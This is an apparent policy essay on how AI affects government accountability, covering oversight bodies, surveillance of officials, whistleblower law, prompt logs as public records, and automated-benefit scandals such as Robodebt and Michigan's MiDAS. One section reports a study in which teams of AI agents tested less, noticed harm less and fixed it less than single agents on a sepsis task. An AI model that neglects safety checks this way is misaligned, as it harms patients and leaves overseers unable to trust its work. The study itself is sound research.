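In 2025 the administration also withheld funding from the council that coordinates the inspectors general and investigates complaints against them. A House Republican bill would abolish the council. The bill's supporters have some evidence, since GAO found that the council often failed to meet requirements when it investigated misconduct, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026). But abolishing the council would leave it unclear who should investigate inspectors general, and a president's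 own staff would be a poor choice.

One acting inspector general said in July 2026 that this was "the best time" to do the job because of the administration's focus on fraud (Newhouse 2026, *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"*). Much of an inspector general's work concerns fraud by outsiders, and AI may well help to find it. But an administration can sincerely support that work and still discourage its auditors from investigating its own officials.

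### Who will run the GAO?

Only Congress, not the president, can remove the comptroller general, who heads GAO for a 15-year term, so the appointment matters a great deal. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Williams Brown, has run the office since.

Under a 1980 law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three candidates to the president for head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations in November 2026. On a Wednesday afternoon, their staff asked some Democratic offices to submit names by 8 a.m. the next day. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee handles the nomination, replied that the parties had submitted separate lists the last time too. They had, but after interviewing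 about 20 candidates over two years. The parties also failed to agree in the 1990s, and President Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own.

Trump chose Eric Ueland, the White House budget official who had suggested in April that AI could keep agencies' documents in line with "presidential intent". At the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Ueland would audit the office he now helps to run. That office has often clashed with GAO over impoundment, which means refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

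The comptroller general can sue to release such money. In a preliminary order in September 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that private groups probably can't sue for it under the Administrative Procedure Act, so it matters more whether the comptroller general is willing to sue. A new comptroller general could also turn down audits that the minority party requests. GAO's career auditors would still do careful work, but only on subjects the comptroller general had approved.

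Ueland has promised to protect GAO's independence, which won over one Republican critic, Senator John Curtis, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026). Another, Thom Tillis, was still blocking the nomination on 2 December. Tillis said he objected to the process, not to Ueland, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Anderson's *GAO Watchdog* (2026) noted that Senate leaders left Ueland out of the package of nominees they hoped to confirm before the new Congress.

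In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget from $812 million to about $415 million, but the final law left it unchanged. Not all of GAO's critics want to weaken it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026) argues that Congress should do more to direct GAO's work, which is reasonable because GAO exists to serve Congress.

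### AI or party loyalty?

The lawmakers who made the requests about VA contracts, reclassified jobs and DOGE's access were Democrats or, in King's case, an independent who sits with them. They were in the minority, so they could not issue subpoenas. Republican chairs could have demanded the VA's list of contracts but mostly chose not to. Party loyalty therefore explains the oversight failures of 2025 and 2026 much better than AI does.

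Madison expected members of Congress to defend their branch out of personal ambition. But a senator who needs the president's voters to win the next primary may serve that ambition better by siding with the president. Tillis, the Republican who held up Ueland, probably felt freer to do so because he is retiring. Still, members of the president's party sometimes support oversight. A bipartisan majority forced the administration to release extensive files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although Democrats say officials improperly withheld many others.

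Congressional oversight will get a better test from January 2027, when Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, will be able to issue subpoenas. OPB's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) includes Elon Musk among the subjects they may investigate. The weather agency's objection to requests from ranking members will lose most of its force, because those members will chair the committees.

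Subpoenas can be hard to enforce. If an official defies one, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. An agency could replace an AI system several times in two years, and it might have few of the old prompts and logs left to hand over unless a law or court order made it keep them.

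Congress could require agencies to keep those records as a condition of their funding. Presidents need spending bills to pass, so they would find it harder to veto one over this condition than to veto a separate bill on AI.

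## How would abuse come to light?

Congress and its auditors usually learn of abuse from officials who report it or leak information, from records that outsiders can legally demand, or from journalists, who often need both the officials and the records.

### How Abu Ghraib became public

In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an American soldier in Iraq, gave military investigators a disc of photographs that showed other soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison. The army announced an investigation in a brief statement but did not release the pictures. In late April CBS broadcast some of them. Days later the reporter Seymour Hersh described in the New Yorker a damning internal army report that he had obtained.

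The American Civil Liberties Union had asked the government for records on its treatment of prisoners in October 2003, with little success. It sued in June 2004, and over the following years the government released more than 100,000 pages. They described abuse at other sites too, which made it harder to blame a few soldiers on one night shift. In 2009 the lawsuit also led to the release of Justice Department memos that had approved the CIA's interrogation methods.

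Few people would have known what records to ask for without the photographs, and if the records hadn't come out, the scandal might have ended with the soldiers pictured. Investigators had promised Darby anonymity, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld named him in a televised hearing, and threats kept him from going home.

### Watching the staff

An official who wants to expose abuse today has to assume that her employer can see what she types. KSL's *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, a Reuters report from April 2025, describes alleged monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Two people said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Elon Musk, including on Microsoft Teams, and a third gave a similar account. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type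 and what you do."

Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched such a system on. The EPA later said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". That statement doesn't rule out using AI to read messages. The sources were repeating what appointees had said, and the appointees may have exaggerated. But the warning could have made staff more careful even if the software never existed.

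Later American cases involved older methods. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had used lie detectors to ask senior staff whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel. At the EPA, staff put their names to an open "declaration of dissent", so the agency could identify them without AI, and it dismissed some of them. Wagner (2026) reported in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* that seven had sued, saying the agency had picked them because they had fewer job protections.

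The best-known foreign example of AI monitoring targeted corruption. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that about 30 Chinese counties and cities had tried a system called Zero Trust, which compared officials' records across many government databases. It had helped catch 8,721 officials for misconduct such as embezzlement. Most of the local governments had since dropped it, partly because it made officials uncomfortable.

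American law puts few limits on employers reading messages sent on work systems. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a police department could read an officer's texts on a pager it had issued, because the department had a work-related reason and kept the search narrow. European law is stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose company had read his messages without properly telling him how far its monitoring went.

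The law does more to limit how an American agency can use what it finds. An official has some First Amendment protection when she speaks as a citizen about a public matter. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this protection doesn't cover what officials write as part of their jobs. The case concerned a prosecutor's memo questioning a search warrant. A government lawyer who warns her managers that a programme is illegal may therefore have less constitutional protection than one who writes to a newspaper.

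Governments also have good reasons to watch their networks. After army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, President Barack Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. Leaks can put people in danger. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel*, noted that foreign spies or criminals could use the exposed details to identify and track intelligence officials. Companies face similar risks. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers thought an alleged attempt to make secret recordings showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

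Software can look for spies without judging anyone's opinions, for instance by flagging an analyst who has copied thousands of files unrelated to his work. But a search for leaks can easily become a search for critics. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration began investigating whether five of its scientists had leaked confidential information about medical devices. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe devices. Monitoring software recorded their screens and keystrokes, and collected their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The files ran to some 80,000 pages. It was impractical to watch the whole agency this way because people had to read the files, but AI could do that reading.

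### What people stop saying

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear the consequences. In an experiment published in 2016, the communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Participants who got the reminder were less willing to voice opinions they thought were unpopular. The effect was concentrated among people who considered the surveillance justified, so it did not depend on distrusting the government.

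PEN America, a writers' group, surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, and 24% had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. PEN was campaigning against surveillance, and its members may worry about it more than most people.

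None of this research covered officials who could lose their jobs over a message. The effect on them could be larger because of that risk, or smaller because many already assume that managers can read their email. If the effect is large, the public loses leaks, and cautious officials may also stop writing messages like "is this legal?" to colleagues, which a judge or reporter might later need.

### Who protects a whistleblower?

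Federal law protects most civil servants who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a serious danger to public health or safety. They can take the information to the press unless it is classified or a law forbids its release, and they can take classified information to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. The law also protects officials who refuse an order that would require them to break the law.

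If her agency punishes her anyway, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates reprisals, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* concedes that this process was already slow and costly. In a 2010 survey by the board, about a third of the employees who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisals.

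Officials in Schedule Policy/Career, whom agencies can dismiss at will, lost this route in 2026. OPM's *Policy Template*, which agencies may adapt, bans the same reprisals as before but sends complaints to the agency's own general counsel. An official has 15 business days to complain, and the general counsel's office should decide within 60 days. The agency head or general counsel can reopen the decision, but nobody outside the agency can review it.

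The template requires an "unbiased" person to decide, but that person works for the agency's top lawyer, who may have approved the order the whistleblower reported.

Bednar (2026) examined the more than 4,800 types of position in the June order in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*. Many involve managing staff, budgets or purchasing, and the list also includes lawyers and epidemiologists. The White House budget office, with 518 employees, put 137 positions on the list. People in such jobs might learn of an order to steer a contract or purge a department.

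The administration says it has kept the protections and changed only who enforces them. OPM announced that the rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination. About 94% of the public comments opposed the change, according to the text of the rule, OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026).

POGO calls whistleblower protections without independent enforcement "merely symbolic". That seems right for the most important cases, where an agency's leaders are accused. A quick internal decision could still help someone whose supervisor retaliated without the leaders' support, but agencies are not always quick. In September 2026, GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* urged the Department of Homeland Security to resolve retaliation complaints on time.

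The old route had also become less independent. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, and under *Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss the board's members too. POGO therefore wants Congress to let whistleblowers go straight to a federal court and ask for a jury. That would do more than restoring the old route, because a president can't dismiss judges.

### Software that keeps secrets

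All these protections are for people. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that government AI will not blow the whistle by default, because its makers will have to design it to keep secrets. They expect that officials may therefore give it their most controversial work.

Suppose 100 people know about an illegal programme and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 5%. A clerk who refuses an order may protect only the people whose cases she handles, whereas leaking it can expose the whole programme. AI may therefore weaken the checks more by reducing the number of people who know about abuse than by reducing the number who could refuse to take part.

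Leaks could become rarer but more revealing, because the five people who remain would know more than a clerk does. A clerk might have only a few puzzling letters, while an AI system's instructions can describe the entire programme and fit on a memory card.

Fewer leaks would also do some good. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the tax agency, gave reporters the tax records of Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. The resulting articles informed a debate about how little tax some billionaires pay, but relied on private records of people who had mostly broken no law. Presidents' staff have leaked such information too, as when someone in Nixon's White House passed details of Gerald Wallace's tax affairs to a columnist. An AI system that kept secrets would not have done so.

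### Are prompts public records?

If fewer people know what a government is doing, records of what it told its AI matter more. In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The release showed that a minister's prompts can be official information.

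Reporters in Washington state obtained far more. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chat logs that cities released under the state's records law. Most were mundane, but some contained details that would not appear in a finished document. One employee gave ChatGPT a link to the campaign website of their boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that candidate. Several logs ended with a question about how to export a chat history, probably because the reporters' request had just arrived.

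Another log led the City of Bellingham to order an independent inquiry. According to My Bellingham Now's *New details emerge following City of Bellingham’s use of AI*, the records suggested that a city employee had used ChatGPT to "ensure" that a preferred applicant won a contract. A lawyer told KNKX, which obtained the records, that tailoring requirements to favour one bidder is often considered a type of bid rigging.

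Washington State's law defines a public record broadly. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), in which a court held that automatic logs of employees' internet use were public records. If those logs are public records, a prompt that an official types to do her job almost certainly is too. But CSDA (2026), an association of local agencies in California, wrote that it was still unclear whether agencies there must keep employees' prompts or disclose what the AI produced.

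Officials can't release a log that nobody saved, even under a broad law. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude at work, but that her ChatGPT conversations were missing because she hadn't been logged in. She considered the work too "transitory" to need keeping, and said she now logs in.

The federal Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls, which should include prompts that officials send to an AI from a work account. But agencies can withhold discussions that led up to a decision, and may argue that asking an AI for a draft counts as such a discussion. DOGE's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants became public because scholars sued, and most people who request records can't afford to sue.

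### Asking for DOGE's records

Records offices were overloaded before Trump's second term. Federal agencies received about 1.5 million records requests in 2024 and had a backlog of more than 200,000. The administration then cut some of the staff who answered them. When CNN asked the personnel office for records on Musk's security clearance in February 2025, an official replied that it had "just got rid of the entire privacy team". In April the health department closed the records office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

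DOGE's records were harder to get, because the government denied that the freedom of information law covered DOGE. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued. On 10 March 2025 a judge cited DOGE's "unusual secrecy" and ordered it to start handing over records, but the group told Reuters in April that it had received none.

The group then sought evidence that DOGE had real authority and so counted as an agency. In June the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow that search. It said an office's ability to persuade others doesn't make it an agency, and that the group shouldn't get the content of DOGE's recommendations. The group therefore had to prove how much power DOGE had without seeing some of the best evidence. If DOGE is only an adviser, its papers are presidential records, which the public can't request until five years after Trump leaves office.

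Requesters can instead ask the agencies where DOGE staff worked. Democracy Docket's *Lawsuit targets records on secret DOGE voter data agreement* describes a 2026 suit by the Democracy Forward Foundation, whose board chair founded the outlet. The foundation is seeking the agreement a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration signed with a political group, and says the agency ignored requests for it. The suit also mentions DOGE's use of the messaging app Signal. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told Reuters that using Signal without saving every message to federal files would be unlawful. But a court can't order an agency to release messages that the app has already deleted.

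### When nobody writes down the reason

Reporters can still uncover a good deal with a little inside help, as ProPublica did with the code that marked veterans' contracts for cancellation. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that a source supplied the code and some of its results. The reporters checked public websites to see which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs had actually cancelled, and spoke to people who knew what the contracts were for. The programmer spoke publicly only after DOGE had fired him.

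This method needs written records to start from. In July 2026 The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, complained that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had improperly spoken at a campaign rally. The Office of Special Counsel closed the case the next day. In *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint*, The Steady State (2026) says it asked for the file and received 102 pages. Its own complaint made up 99 of them, and the rest were the letter closing the case and the email that delivered it. The office may have searched badly, or it may have had no other records.

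The freedom of information law gives people access to existing records but doesn't require an agency to write down its reasons. If the minister's benefits agency kept its AI system's decisions but deleted the prompts, reporters could count the people who had lost their payments and might notice that they were people the government disliked. To prove that somebody had chosen them for that reason, the reporters would probably need testimony from one of the few people who had seen the prompts.

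## Who answers for a decision that AI made?

Even if reporters prove that the benefits agency stopped people's payments unlawfully, somebody still has to answer for it. Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, correcting it or bearing the consequences, and a government may do one without the others. It can publish a frank account of what went wrong without refunding anyone, or pay all the money back and leave the officials responsible in their jobs. An accountability gap exists when a decision does harm and no person can properly answer for it.

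### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish people for things they could not have known, and blaming the whole organisation means no individual is held responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, what she knew, and whether she could have acted differently. Software involves more people in the decision, including the contractor who built it and the designers who now hold much of the discretion that clerks once had.

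The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. She called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had apparently been watching a television show and bore some of the blame, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

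Governments often promise that a human will approve every decision an AI system makes. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If the system is right 98% of the time, she has to find eight errors among 392 correct decisions. She has to write an explanation to overrule the system but can agree with one click. Her signature gives the agency someone to blame, but she may not have checked the decision. Similarly, DOGE's staff could not name a humanities grant they had spared by overruling ChatGPT.

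### Do officials defer to software?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the recent childcare benefits affair had made them wary.

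Other experiments also suggest that people use AI advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that agreed with their own judgement, and that adding an explanation made no difference. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

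These results give little support to the idea that officials blindly obey computers. Reviewers are more likely to catch the errors they would have disagreed with anyway and miss the ones that fit their prejudices. But participants in such experiments judge a few cases, not 400 a day, so the studies probably understate how often tired clerks approve decisions without checking them.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a longer period, and treated the result as each person's actual fortnightly income. An expert witness explained in The Conversation that this method assumed steady earnings all year, which is especially unlikely for students. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then studied for six months on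 benefits and correctly reported no income. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was studying. Unless she could explain the discrepancy, she would owe the government money.

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Department lawyers had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The royal commission that reported in 2023 thought the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but ministers kept it going for almost three more years.

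Taxpayers have borne most of the cost. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, which supported claims that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

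Few individuals have faced consequences. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible, resigned from a senior defence post in 2023. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer them for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators.

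The anti-corruption commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to cabinet and later became prime minister. It blamed the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The royal commission had been harsher, finding that Morrison knew lawyers had said the law would need to change and did not ask why that warning had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, because failing to ask a question is not corruption. But this leaves a minister who avoids asking better off than one who asks and goes ahead anyway.

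### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who receive childcare benefits must pay part of the cost themselves. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing. If she had received €10,000 and fallen €200 short, she had to repay all €10,000. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which applications to check, and the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score.

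The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell deep into debt. More than a thousand of their children went into care, though statisticians could not say how often the debts were the reason.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the agency, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo. The national ombudsman criticised the agency that August. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so for years parents who sued lost because of the rule.

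The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet followed in January 2021. But Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. Victims are entitled to at least €30,000 each, and the total cost runs to billions of euros. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating victims.

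### Michigan's unemployment system

In 2013, Michigan introduced the MiDAS system to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. It compared their reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread earnings over weeks when the person had not worked. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it could find the person guilty of fraud and add a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the system's conclusions.

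*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency changed the system in 2015 after public criticism, but the state fought a class action until 2022. It then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports that the contractors who built and sold the system settled a separate suit with four claimants for $180,000.

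The changes in the agency's leadership in 2020 and 2021, which Carr describes as part of the response, are weak evidence that anyone was held accountable for MiDAS. Steve Gray, the director who resigned in 2020, had joined only the year before. Earlier, as a lawyer at a university clinic, he had fought the agency over its false accusations.

### What simple software could do

None of these governments used modern AI. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but the rule that ruined parents came from how officials read a statute. Software let the agencies apply a bad rule to far more people than staff could have handled. All three agencies also saved work by making people prove they did not owe the money.

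A modern AI system might have read the student's payslips and taken no action against her. But because the rules were simple, a lawyer with a calculator could show what was wrong with them. If a model had weighed hundreds of details and written each person a plausible letter, it would have been harder to show that thousands of people had suffered the same error. Even with rules this simple, only a royal commission with the power to demand documents could establish what Australian officials had known.

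### Do people blame the machine?

A politician might hope that voters will be more forgiving of a decision made by a computer. In eight studies of hiring, Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination when an algorithm rather than a person was responsible, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. Participants thought an algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced.

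Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked three samples of Americans about judges who had followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Respondents blamed the judges no less when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from another source. Those who thought a judge had abdicated responsibility by following the algorithm blamed the judge more.

Neither study covered a minister who had ordered the system, so there is little evidence on politicians. Rutte's victory in 2021 doesn't settle the matter either, because Dutch voters were also judging how he had handled the pandemic. The hiring studies suggest that politicians gain most when discrimination looks accidental, which gives them a reason not to find out what their software does.

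### When the many hands are AI agents

Agencies may soon divide a decision among AI agents as they now divide it among officials. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write software that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set a safety target and a spending limit that could not both be met, so each program showed which goal the agent or team had favoured.

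With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so doing well on one task did not predict doing well on the other.

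Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

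Thompson's problem of many hands therefore seems to arise even among workers with no careers to protect. The evidence is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and the explanation fitted the news task less well. A government also couldn't meaningfully punish an AI serving as safety lead, so a person would still have to answer for the team.

### Albania's AI minister

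Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, is responsible for the AI "minister" Diella, so parliament formally knows whom to question. A company that unfairly lost a contract would presumably still file its complaint against the public body that awarded the contract. But Diella can't resign, refuse to sign a contract, or testify against the prime minister, as a human minister could, and parliament is unlikely to remove Rama over one contract.

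Diella, Albania's AI minister, began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). The agency is now under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

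The investigation concerns people at the agency and does not show that Diella favoured anyone. But it does weaken the argument that an AI minister can be trusted because it can't take bribes, as the people who control the software still can. Rama continues to defend the idea. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

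### Would the usual remedies have worked?

A common proposal is to make a named official responsible for each system. During Robodebt, Australia already had responsible ministers and department heads, but each could say that someone else had checked the law. Requiring one person to certify that income averaging was lawful, and to attach the 2014 legal advice, would have helped more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended something close to this for proposals that go to cabinet. In Michigan, a named official might have asked why so many fraud findings were being overturned on appeal. But she would also have needed the power to switch the system off. Without it, she would have taken the blame for failures she couldn't prevent, a position known as a "moral crumple zone".

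Strict state liability would make the government pay for the harm its system causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. It would have helped most in Michigan, where the state's supreme court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could sue for damages. Australians might also have received more in 2021, when no one could yet prove what officials had known. It would have done little for Dutch parents before 2019, because the courts considered the demands correct. The money also comes from taxpayers, so liability deters officials only if someone in government worries about the bill. A treasury that expected to pay for Robodebt's mistakes would have had good reason to ask for the legal advice.

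Since 2018, European Union law has given people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. That would not have protected the Dutch parents, because officials handled their cases and applied the same harsh rule. In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person had some involvement, Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much human involvement helped, but nearly half of the findings were wrong even with it. An Australian official who had to obtain payslips before claiming a debt would have caught most of the errors, but Robodebt kept its costs down by leaving that work to benefit claimants.

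Australians could get a human decision by appealing to a tribunal, whose members repeatedly rejected income averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the software kept sending the same kind of demand to everyone else. The royal commission recommended publishing such rulings when they raise significant points of law, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses such a case either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. That rule would probably have ended Robodebt years earlier.

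## Can AI strengthen the checks?

Courts, auditors and legislatures need time and staff to use remedies like these, and AI could give them more of both.

### Who gets the tools

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls AI a "power-enhancing technology" that makes its user better able to shape the world, whether the user is a judge, a legislator or an agency. One example is Medicare, the US health programme for older people. In 2025 it began to reward contractors for using AI to reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. The same kind of software could instead shorten the wait for approval.

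In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders conclude that who gets AI, and on what terms, matters most. They want individual judges and legislators to choose and control their own tools, and worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary. A legislator could use AI to turn her principles into a bill without a lobbyist's help, but if her office uses it to write whatever party leaders want, she has given her power away. Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to help lawmakers write more complex laws, which would leave less for the executive to decide.

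This is persuasive as far as it goes, but an auditor who can't get the records gains nothing from a tool that reads them.

### Brazil's tender screening

In 2014, auditors at Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits the federal government from inside the executive, built a program called Alice to check public tenders. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) describe how it works in *Alice*. Every day it downloads new tenders, searches them for terms that restrict competition, and compares their details with other databases. It emails alerts to auditors and the buying agency. For the riskiest purchases it also opens an audit, and auditors have eight days from publication to confirm or dismiss the alert, so the agency can often fix a tender before bidding starts. Borges, Belga and colleagues report in *ALICE* that an ordinary audit takes 400 days on average.

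From 2019 to June 2022, agencies suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$9.7 billion (about $1.8 billion) after Alice flagged them. The CGU managed this with fewer staff, down from 2,884 in 2012 to 2,060 in 2020. The total doesn't measure savings, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and run it again. Jornal Panorama Minas, a regional newspaper, put the savings for 2024 at R$257 million.

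The developers' early problems had little to do with AI. The government's purchasing site blocked automatic downloads with puzzles that only people could solve, and the state computing company would have charged for access and put the request in a queue. One auditor used his own money to pay an outside service about 50 cents per thousand puzzles to have people solve them. By 2018 the CGU had stopped using Alice. The technology worked, but nobody was required to act on its alerts. The CGU then made Alice part of its normal audit process, though in 2021 auditors recorded reviews of only 646 of 4,528 alerts. They may have settled some of the others informally.

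In 2016 the CGU gave Alice to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the government on behalf of Congress. The court reported that it used Alice to follow 95 information technology tenders in 2022 and early 2023, and that agencies revoked or suspended 26 of them. Menezes (2022) found that the court's use of Alice had averted about R$291 million of improper spending from 2017 to 2020, but that the court had held few officials responsible. Rocha and colleagues cite R$3.8 billion in benefits for 2019 alone, so the estimates depend on what one counts.

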